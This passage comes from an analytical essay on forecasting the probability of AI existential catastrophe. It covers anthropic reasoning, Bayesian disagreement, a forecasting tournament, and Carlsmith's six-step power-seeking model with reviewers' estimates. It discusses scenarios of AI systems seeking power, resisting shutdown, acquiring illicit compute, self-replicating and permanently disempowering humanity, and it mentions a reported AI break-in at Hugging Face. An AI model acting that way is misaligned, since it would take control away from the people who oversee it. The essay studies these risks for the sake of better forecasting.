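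Counting people instead of years gives a much higher figure. The *doomsday argument* treats each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Such a draw is unlikely to be among the very first, which is evidence against a future with vastly more people than the past. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this argument to conclude that the annual risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2%. A constant annual risk of 0.2% would amount to about 18% over a century (calculated). The paper's estimate includes man-made catastrophes, so it doesn't contradict the bounds on natural extinction, but it depends on a contested choice of reference class.

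### Survivors and their records

Another outside view appeals to failed predictions of doom. According to *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, sceptics point out that when people think the world is about to change tremendously, it usually doesn't. To turn this into a prior, they have to count the failed predictions, and the result depends on which ones they include. Laplace's rule gives 0.5% after 200 failed prophecies of every kind, but 8% after ten failed warnings based on science (calculated). The record also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

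The same objection applies to the record of natural survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that Earth's long survival cannot show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers necessarily live in places that have escaped them. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model. A catastrophe strikes with probability P, and humans survive it with probability Q. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that survivors have such a catastrophe in their past is:

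PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, the chance that survivors will find it in their past is only 9% (calculated). Survivors who took their history at face value would badly underestimate the danger, an error the paper calls anthropic overconfidence. If nobody can survive the catastrophe, it never appears in anyone's past, however common it is.

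Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a long record is still informative. They add a step to their model, such as the development of language or science, that humans must reach before they can study their past. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, any population that reached that step would have to do so quickly and would look back on a short history, whereas humans look back on 200,000 years. When the step can happen by chance at any time, correcting for survivorship raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is.

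The reply fails if science always takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, because every surviving population would then have a long history, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed period implausible because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

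Suppose the annual extinction rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Taken at face value, 200,000 years of survival favours the lower rate by a factor of about 400 million (calculated). If observers could not have existed any sooner and must take their existence as given, the factor is 1. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the objection more generally, arguing that our inability to observe certain catastrophes does not bias estimates from the historical record.

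### Other species and near misses

Some evidence doesn't depend on human survival. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, use the ages of planets. If catastrophes from space or from unstable physics often destroyed planets, observers would be more likely to find themselves on a planet that formed early. Earth formed relatively late. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that such events strike a planet less than once per billion years.

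The fossil record of other species provides a further check. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite mammal extinction rates of at most about 1.8 per million species-years, well below their most conservative bound of 1 in 14,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. But our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction, so those extinctions are also evidence about what happens when a more capable group arrives.

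Near misses are informative because people survive to record them. The Toba volcano in Sumatra erupted about 74,000 years ago, and one speculative hypothesis holds that only around 1,000 humans survived. If that were true, humanity's survival would look like luck. But most great ape species show no population collapse at that time, and people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

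For newer dangers, a near miss can supply one factor in a risk estimate. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their highest bound on the annual risk of natural extinction. An estimate based on a near miss involving AI would need an assumption similar to the 0.1%.

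### Whether to argue about priors

Critics complain that having so many reference classes leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff concedes that there are many classes, but replies that some are more plausible than others and that people can at least see which ones a very high or low estimate requires. He recommends starting from a reference class and then updating on the arguments.

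Others would rather leave priors out of the debate. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity at 2.6%. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to the blogger calling Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident. Harms argues that the blogger knows almost nothing about the experiences and priors behind their pessimism, and that it is wiser to discuss ideas than whether somebody has the right posterior.

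In the discussion that followed, a critic described someone who claims to have a 62% chance of being murdered within a year. The critic argued that citing the murder rate is a reasonable response, even without knowing the reasons for the claim. A defender of the post replied that sane people share a prior about murder, so someone who claims 62% must have surprising evidence, whereas no such shared prior exists for AI.

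The defender gave a hypothetical example of what can happen without a shared prior. Yudkowsky starts at 80% and the blogger at 0.2%, and after seeing the same evidence they reach 99% and 5%. Yudkowsky's odds rise from 4 to 99 and the blogger's from 0.002 to 0.053, so both have applied a likelihood ratio of about 25 (calculated) and agree on how strong the evidence is. Their odds differ by a factor of about 2,000 both before and after the evidence, and about the same factor separates the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range for extinction. The example doesn't show whether further evidence would close such a gap.

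People with different priors can also arrive at the same posterior, so the defender wanted people to compare likelihoods. The defender made an exception for predicting how somebody will act, because that depends on the posterior.

The critic answered that a gap as wide as 99% against 5% usually comes from the ideas themselves, and gave the example of a person who has had two best friends, one of whom was murdered, and who therefore adopts a 50% prior for their own murder. The person calls this number a prior, but it is a bad inference from two cases, and a rule against debating priors would keep others from challenging it.

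That last example weakens the case for debating only likelihoods, because many priors about AI also contain inferences that other people can check. Someone who starts at 50% because of the megafauna has decided that chimpanzees don't belong in the reference class, and a critic can dispute that decision without knowing the person's private experience. Asking where a prior came from can also expose double counting. A forecaster who takes the species class as a prior, then raises the odds because the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, has used much the same fact twice.

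## Whether new evidence can correct the prior

Enough evidence can correct even a badly chosen prior. Suppose two engineers are testing a machine that fails in either 10% or 1% of its trials. One thinks the 10% rate is 90% likely, and the other thinks it is 10% likely. They then watch 100 trials without a failure, a result about 14,000 times more likely if the rate is 1% than if it is 10%. Both engineers now give the 10% rate a probability below 0.1% (calculated).

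The engineers' odds still differ by a factor of 81, as they did at the start. Their probabilities are close only because the evidence has pushed both near 0%. If the priors are far apart, this convergence takes a lot of evidence. If, hypothetically, Yudkowsky started at 80% and the blogger at 0.2%, both would fall below 1% after evidence of about 400 to 1 against catastrophe, but both would exceed 99% only after evidence of about 50,000 to 1 in favour of it (calculated).

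### What the convergence theorem requires

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result about two people who keep learning from the same evidence. They measured disagreement by the largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any single event. Nielsen and Stewart explain in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that the first person is certain this difference will shrink towards zero under two conditions. The evidence must eventually settle every question on which the two have opinions, and the first person must give zero probability to every event to which the second gives zero probability.

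If two people assign zero probability to exactly the same events, both expect to agree, and that agreement covers the entire future path of the data, according to QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions*. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this condition as agreeing on which events are possible. Two people can meet it when one gives an event a probability of 99% and the other 1%, but not when the probabilities are zero and one in a million, even though those numbers are much closer together.

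Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require people to meet this condition, since there is no principled way to decide whose assignments of zero probability everyone else should share. If the first person does not meet it but can still learn the same evidence, they must give some probability to disagreeing forever. The theorem also makes each person certain of agreement only according to their own prior, so it does not guarantee agreement for someone whose prior gave zero probability to the way the world actually turns out.

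For AI catastrophe, the condition about evidence is the bigger problem. The theorem applies as evidence accumulates without end, and it gives no bound on how long two people's estimates will take to become close. A government deciding this year whether to permit a training run has to use the limited evidence available now.

### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Over any finite period, shared evidence can increase a disagreement. The gap can widen even when both people move in the same direction. For example, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises one person's probability from 1% to 9% and another's from 20% to 71% (calculated). Nielsen and Stewart study *polarization*, in which the lower probability falls and the higher one rises. They show that this happens exactly when the person with the lower probability assigns the evidence a likelihood ratio below 1 and the person with the higher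 probability assigns it one above 1. In their example, two polling experts consider an election with two candidates from each party. One expert thinks a certain candidate of the first party is the weakest of the four, and the other thinks she is the strongest. After she wins her primary and the second party nominates its own candidate, both experts apply Bayes' theorem correctly, but the first expert's probability that her party will win the election falls from 42% to 33%, while the second expert's rises from 58% to 67%.

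Evidence can even create disagreement between people who start with the same probability. Suppose two people give some proposition probabilities of 10% and 90%, and both expect a fair coin to land independently of it. Each gives a 50% chance to a "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and the proposition is true, or tails and it is false. After the coin lands heads, their probabilities of a match are 10% and 90%. A serious AI accident could likewise lead two people with the same overall estimate of risk to different estimates if they disagree about whether governments act on warnings.

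Psychologists have often treated such divergence as a sign of bias, for instance when people on both sides of the death penalty debate read the same conflicting studies and became surer of their views. But *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern et al.) reports that divergence was relatively common in simulations of the Bayesian models it considered. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can push Bayesians towards opposite extremes on each of several issues while making each person's set of views more consistent. The same news could therefore move two people further apart on how soon superhuman AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope.

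### The argument from non-canonical probabilities

A February 2026 forum essay, *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, applies these problems to AI. No journal has refereed it, and its author describes the mathematics as mostly standard, with a few additions and one unproved conjecture. The essay calls a probability *canonical* if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical even though nobody has seen such an impact, because measurements of orbits would move people with different priors towards the same narrow estimate.

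The author contrasts this with two theories of AI, one in which advanced systems escape human control by default and another in which institutions adapt and keep the technology safe. If both fit the history of AI so far about equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and the posterior odds stay near the prior odds. The econometrician Charles Manski's term for this is *partial identification*, meaning that the data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. Where a forecaster's estimate falls within the range then depends on the framework they started from.

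The author argues that averaging over many theories, including moderate ones, does not stop the estimate from depending on the choice of framework. Frameworks work like programming languages. Each makes some theories short to state, and a reasoner who favours simplicity gives those theories a higher prior. Changing the framework can make a group of high-risk theories simple and a group of low-risk theories complicated, which shifts the average. The length of the instructions for translating between the frameworks limits this shift, so the argument does not justify every possible estimate.

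With two groups of theories, the calculation is simple. If a person gives the high-risk group a weight w, and the two groups give catastrophe probabilities of h and l, then:

P(catastrophe) = w × h + (1 − w) × l

Suppose the high-risk theory gives catastrophe an 80% probability and the low-risk theory gives it 2%. A pessimist favours the high-risk theory by 8 to 1, and an optimist favours the low-risk theory by 8 to 1. The next table shows their calculated probabilities of catastrophe as they receive independent pieces of evidence that each favour the low-risk theory by 2 to 1.

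| Pieces of evidence | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 11% | 61 |
| 1 | 64% | 7% | 58 |
| 3 | 41% | 3% | 38 |
| 6 | 11% | 2% | 9 |

The first piece of evidence barely narrows the gap between the pessimist and the optimist, but six pieces bring the pessimist down to the optimist's starting estimate. If the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 1, every row would match the first. The argument therefore depends on how much discriminating evidence arrives before somebody has to act, which is an empirical question.

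The author also expects people to interpret the same events in opposite ways. Suppose a company releases a model that finds many unknown flaws in software. Under one framework, this shows that capabilities are outrunning control, while under the other it is the warning that prompts governments to regulate in time. If the pessimist treats the release as 2-to-1 evidence for the high-risk theory and the optimist treats it as 2-to-1 evidence for the low-risk one, their estimates move to 75% and 7%, and the gap between them widens from 61 points to 69 (calculated).

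In the resulting model, the distance between two frameworks, measured in log odds, follows a random walk. The pessimist's odds start at 64 times the optimist's, or six doublings. If each disputed event doubles or halves that ratio, and 40% of them double it, the two need an average of 30 disputed events to agree. If 49% double it, they need an average of 300 (calculated). If most disputed events widen the distance, the two may never agree.

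Measuring the disagreement in log odds makes it look more durable than it is. Evidence that both sides interpret the same way does not change the distance between their log odds, so by this measure the two engineers never came closer, even though both ended below 0.1%. For most decisions, the difference between 0.07% and 0.001% would not matter.

### Whether everyday evidence discriminates

The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh the priors is too strong for any theory that says when catastrophe is likely. Suppose the 80% and 2% are probabilities of catastrophe within 50 years, each spread at a constant annual rate. Twenty-five safe years would then favour the low-risk theory by 2.2 to 1, and a thousand would favour it by tens of trillions to 1 (calculated). Safe years provide no evidence only if both theories place the danger after something that has not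 yet happened. Hubinger's position comes close to this because he worries about a later superintelligence, so a safe decade before it arrived would give him little evidence about the risk.

A reader raised a broader objection in the comments under the essay. Aliens whose planet had never been hit by a large meteor could still use physics learned from other things to work out what a Moon-sized one would do. The reader argued that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics bear on AI risk in the same way, because the people who debate it rely on models of how the world works, and other facts can test those models.

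The author answered that everyone accepts the mechanics of meteors, while the mechanism for AI is itself in dispute. The author is right that if two theories predict the record identically, neither more data of the same kind nor unlimited computing power can separate them, but does not take two detailed theories of AI risk and check that they do. The author concedes that frameworks differ in accuracy on some points and adds that successful models are modular, which seems to mean that a proponent can repair the failing part and keep the forecast. But a theory with many repairs takes longer to state, and by the author's own rule a longer theory gets a lower prior.

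The essay's imagined reasoners also satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition that neither assigns zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, because each gives some weight to every computable theory that fits the data. A footnote considers reasoners who give each other's main mechanism a probability of exactly zero, and their disagreement could last forever. For everyone else, the argument gives a reason to expect slow convergence, perhaps slower than AI development, but no reason to expect that they will never converge.

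The essay also discusses how the event is defined. Nobody can confirm by watching for a finite time that humanity has lost its potential forever, because it might recover later. Any program that sorts simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" after a finite time will therefore misclassify some of them. This is a difficulty for existential catastrophe, but much less of one for extinction, which happens at a particular time.

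### Agreeing on precursors in advance

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to choose an observable event that must come before a catastrophe and agree beforehand which way it should shift both camps' estimates. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own.

Suppose the pessimist and the optimist agree that such an event has a 60% chance of happening by 2030 under the high-risk theory and a 10% chance under the low-risk theory. If it happens, their estimates rise from 71% and 11% to 78% and 35%. If it does not, they fall to 63% and 6%. The gap between them shrinks from 61 points to 43 if the event happens and to 57 if it does not (calculated).

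The agreement has to cover the size of the update as well as its direction, since two people who both call an event bad news may still assign it likelihood ratios of 1.1 and 10. The event must also happen early enough to leave time for a response. Real events seldom fit the wording of an agreement exactly, so either side can say that this was not the precursor it had in mind.

### Sceptics and worriers who tried to find the decisive question

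The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this remedy in 2022, three years before the essay appeared, when it ran a tournament that brought together specialists and *superforecasters*, generalists with strong forecasting records. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

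In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

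The participants forecast existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept annual world output below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The definition excluded futures in which billions of people live under AI systems they cannot remove. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of that fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

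Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

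An illustration in their report helps to explain why the figure is so small. A concerned participant at 25% and a sceptic at 1% each have a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower the concerned participant's estimate to 6.2% and raise the sceptic's to 3.4%, while a "no" would move them to 29.7% and 0.4%. If both were forecasting the same question, a "yes" would leave them 3 points apart and a "no" 29 points apart. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average gap would be 24 points, the same as it is now (calculated).

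That match follows from the rules of probability. If two people agree on how likely each answer is, and no answer would reverse their order, the average gap after the answer equals the present gap. A question will therefore usually narrow a disagreement on average only if the two sides differ on how likely each answer is. The pessimist and the optimist did differ in the computing example, where their probabilities for the precursor were 54% and 16% (calculated). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives a related reason for modest expectations. If a single question could remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

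The groups largely agreed on many near-term matters. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains. They differed on what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics' median probability of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, against 40% for the concerned group. Because the disagreement concerns what happens over centuries, little evidence bearing on it will appear by 2030.

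Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, whereas concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, one of the reference classes behind the highest priors. The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about research into controlling AI, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

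These results fit the essay's claim that near-term evidence does little to distinguish between hypotheses, but they support it only weakly. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and the 5% is only the narrowing they expected from questions they had thought of. A rare answer could also narrow the gap far more than the expected 5%.

### Predictable updating

The averaging rule also limits what forecasters can expect of their own future beliefs. A Bayesian's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by the chance of each, which mathematicians call the *martingale property*. Carlsmith has drawn out what this means for AI risk. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% probability now should see less than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. With a larger chance, those futures alone would pull the average above 1%. In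 general:

chance of ever rising from p to q ≤ p / q

Nobody should therefore think their estimate is more likely than not to double at some point. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should be at least 99% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. Carlsmith suspects that many people break this rule by giving AI catastrophe a low probability and then becoming much more worried each time a company releases an impressive model, even though they could have predicted such models.

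The limit applies only to the average of the possible future estimates, so a forecaster can still predict which way their estimate will probably move. A forecaster at 1% may see a 90% chance of rising to 1.1% and a 10% chance of falling to 0.1%, since these average to 1%. A larger rise can also be reasonable when the risk depends on a condition. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that superhuman AI arrives by a certain date and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, which makes 1% overall. They then have a 20% chance of raising their estimate to 5% because the technology has arrived, and this is the highest chance the rule allows for a rise from 1% to 5%.

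In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst rejects the common view that polarization is largely irrational, but uses the same property to argue that standard rational models cannot fully explain it. These models can explain persistent disagreement and opposite reactions to the same evidence, but not beliefs that drift in a direction people could have foreseen, as happens when ideological groups sort themselves. The institute's project found a possible sign of such drift among its own participants. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because a trusted colleague's change of mind would point to surprising new information, but they could not rule out that participants would simply defer to their peers.

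Following the rule doesn't make a prior correct. A forecaster at 0.1% and a forecaster at 50% can both follow it, and each will expect the other's estimate to change more. The rule also assumes that the forecaster keeps the same model. Someone who discovers a route to catastrophe that they had never considered has changed the model, and the old average did not include that route.

### The Hugging Face break-in as evidence

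The hacking of Hugging Face's servers by AI systems in 2026 illustrates these limits. The more a forecaster expected the event, the lower the limit on how far it can raise their estimate, because the chance of catastrophe after an event cannot exceed the earlier chance divided by the probability they had given the event. If a concerned forecaster who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% had given such a break-in by 2026 an 80% chance, it could raise their estimate to 25% at most. If a sceptic at 0.12% had given it only a 10% chance, their estimate could rise at most tenfold, to 1.2% (calculated). Even if both made the largest possible update, they would remain almost 24 percentage points apart.

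Forecasters can also dispute the direction of the update, since Carlsmith's nuclear and climate comparisons lead to opposite conclusions about whether a contained accident makes catastrophe more or less likely. A forecaster who starts at 10% moves to 18% if they think a break-in was twice as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, and to 7% if they think it was only two-thirds as probable (calculated). The sceptics in the institute's project had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them, but a break-in is not the METR finding they had discussed, so they could reasonably say that their crux remains unresolved.

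Much of this dispute is about how people will respond to the event, which can be observed separately. Suppose two forecasters who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% set aside their disagreement about the break-in and ask whether binding safety rules will follow within two years. They agree that the chance of such rules is 60% if the world avoids catastrophe and 30% if it does not. If the rules come, both should lower their estimate to about 5%, and if they do not, both should raise it to about 16% (calculated). The 60% and 30% are still judgements, but the forecasters can write them down before they know the outcome.

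## Carlsmith's six-step model and the number of steps

A chain model splits the hard judgement of how likely a catastrophe is into easier ones, just as asking separately whether safety rules will follow an accident splits one hard judgement into two. Carlsmith published a probability and his reasons for each step of his model, and Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for theirs, so readers can see which steps people disagree about and how much each disagreement matters.

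Carlsmith's model concerns AI systems that make plans and understand how power over people would affect those plans. These systems also outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. The table paraphrases his six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, and its last column gives the running product of the probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
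|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
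| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives premise 3 40% because he sees serious considerations on both sides. Developers search for systems that perform well, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But training hard against any observable attempt to gain power might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many problems unless a system hides them. He gives premise 5 the same 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of control of the world.

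Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% without giving new values for the steps. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future in the "double-digit" range. That range runs from 10% to 99% and, unlike the 2022 figure, has no deadline, so we can't tell from it whether his estimate for 2070 has changed again.

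### Which step matters most

Multiplying any step's probability by some factor multiplies the total by the same factor. If Carlsmith raised any of his first five probabilities by a tenth of its value, the total would go from 5.1% to 5.7%. Adding ten percentage points to a step has more effect when its probability is low. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 50% gives a total of 6.4%, while raising premise 2 from 80% to 90% gives 5.8% (calculated).

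The total is therefore most sensitive to the step with the largest ratio between the highest and lowest values a person finds plausible. Raising a step from 75% to 95% increases the total by only about a quarter, while raising one from 1% to 5% multiplies it by five, even though the change is four percentage points rather than twenty. In Carlsmith's model, if someone thinks premise 3 could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, that uncertainty alone puts the total between 1.3% and 10.3%. Varying premise 6 from 80% to 100% only moves the total from 4.3% to 5.4% (calculated).

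A single step also has much more room to lower the estimate than to raise it. A critic who puts one premise near zero brings the whole product near zero, but even complete certainty about either premise 3 or premise 5 would raise Carlsmith's total only to 12.8% (calculated). To reach 50% with his model, a critic has to disagree with him about several steps.

Modest disagreements in the same direction are enough to move it a long way, however. The following test changes each of the first five premises by ten points and leaves the sixth at 95% (calculated):

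| First five premises | Total |
|---|---|
| Ten points lower | 1.8% |
| As Carlsmith gave them | 5.1% |
| Ten points higher | 12.0% |

Carlsmith's low and high settings gave a wider range, from about 1% to about 40%. Six equal steps would each have to be 46% to give the lower figure and 86% to give the higher one (calculated). He says his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. His May 2022 revision falls just outside that range. He could have reached 10% by doubling premise 5 alone, or by raising each of the first five premises by about 15% of its value (calculated).

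Changing one step of the model can require changing others. If the systems in premise 1 arrived tomorrow, its probability would rise from 65% to 100%, which would raise the total to 7.9% if the other steps stayed the same (calculated). But an early arrival would also leave less time to learn how to control the systems, which affects premises 3 to 5. Carlsmith's probabilities for those premises were averages over all the dates up to 2070 at which the technology might appear, so a reader who learns the date has to revise them.

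### Twelve reviewers and a panel of superforecasters

Twelve reviewers published their assessments of the report. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3% (calculated). Open Philanthropy also funded reviews by 21 superforecasters, whose final medians date from May 2023. The table shows some of the answers for premises 1 to 6.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
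|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
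| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is 84 times Aschenbrenner's, although the two differ by less than a factor of five on each premise (calculated). The disagreement between Carlsmith and Thorstad is more concentrated. Carlsmith's product is about 230,000 times Thorstad's, and premises 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of 32,000 (calculated). Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would tend to seek power at all, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

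Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but for almost opposite reasons, so the same news could change their estimates by very different amounts. Wallace doubted that the technology would arrive by 2070 but thought large failures very likely if the first three premises held. The engineer expected the technology to arrive but doubted that it would cause a trillion dollars of damage. If premise 1 came true and their other answers stayed the same, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's to 2.5% (calculated).

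The superforecasters' low total is also misleading about where they disagreed with Carlsmith. They were more worried than he was about the first three premises, for which their medians multiply to 42% and his estimates to 21%. For the last three, their medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25% (calculated). Part of that difference isn't about forecasting, because Carlsmith regards premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, as largely a question of ethics. The superforecasters' 40% for that premise, compared with his 95%, lowers their product by a factor of 2.4.

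Some of the spread may come from people reading the premises differently. The questionnaire, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, requested rough probabilities for claims it described as imprecise. The reviewers also weren't a random sample, so their median is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. Carlsmith gives a similar warning about his own judgement, since the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it.

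### Splitting a step

The choice of how many steps to use can also change the estimate, even when nobody's view of the world has changed. Suppose someone divides premise 5 into three parts: the AI systems resist attempts to shut them down, then gain control of what people depend on, and then keep that control permanently. Three equal probabilities must each be about 74% to multiply to the original 40%. A forecaster who gives each part 75% gets 42%, but one who gives each part 60% gets 22%. The second forecaster's total probability of catastrophe falls from 5.1% to 2.8%, and dividing premise 3 into three parts at 60% each lowers it further to 1.5% (calculated).

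In ordinary speech, both 60% and 75% mean "probably". A forecaster who can't reliably tell them apart will get different answers from a detailed model and a simple one.

Carlsmith himself notes that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise pushes the total down. He adds that they may also find it hard to imagine having really learned that the earlier premises were true. He therefore tried a version with three premises, giving 65% to the technology being feasible, 35% to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 20% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from the six-step version.

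The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions and was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He calls the exercise a start and doubts that it does much to remove the bias. A better test would be to give one group the short version and another group the long version, so that nobody could adjust one set of answers to fit the other.

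### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this kind of error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the mathematics and AI website Arbital, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage and put his overall chance at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

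Trump's later success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The article accepts that a low early estimate may have been reasonable, but criticizes the 25% because a candidate who has already survived four difficult stages is probably stronger than he looked at the beginning. His chances at the remaining stages should therefore be higher than 50%.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate faces six stages. There is a 10% chance that he is strong and has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he is weak and has a 45% chance at each. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is 49.5%, so a forecaster who used that figure for all six would put his chance of passing them all at 1.5%. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chance of passing the next stage rises from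 49.5% at the first to 74% at the fifth and 80% at the sixth. His true chance of passing all six is 6.1%, about four times the forecaster's estimate.

Yudkowsky lists two further errors. The event may not require every listed stage, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver had counted as the last stage. And because people tend to choose middling probabilities, a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. He concludes that people should stop using the method altogether.

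In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. If people try to look reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps about 50%, the answer will be near 1 in 2^n whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two numbers, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the multi-step format.

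Soares's answers suggest that the number of steps explains only a small part of his disagreement with Carlsmith. For the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he chose numbers quickly and got 69%. The extra steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, while the gap between him and Carlsmith is more than sixty. He agrees that a gap that large implies substantial disagreement about AI itself. He expects the technology sooner, thinks it much harder to control, and doubts that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually stop short of killing everyone. However, extra steps would probably lower the estimate more for somebody who avoids numbers like 95%, so Soares's eight-point drop can't be used to measure the bias in Carlsmith's figure.

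### When a chain is valid

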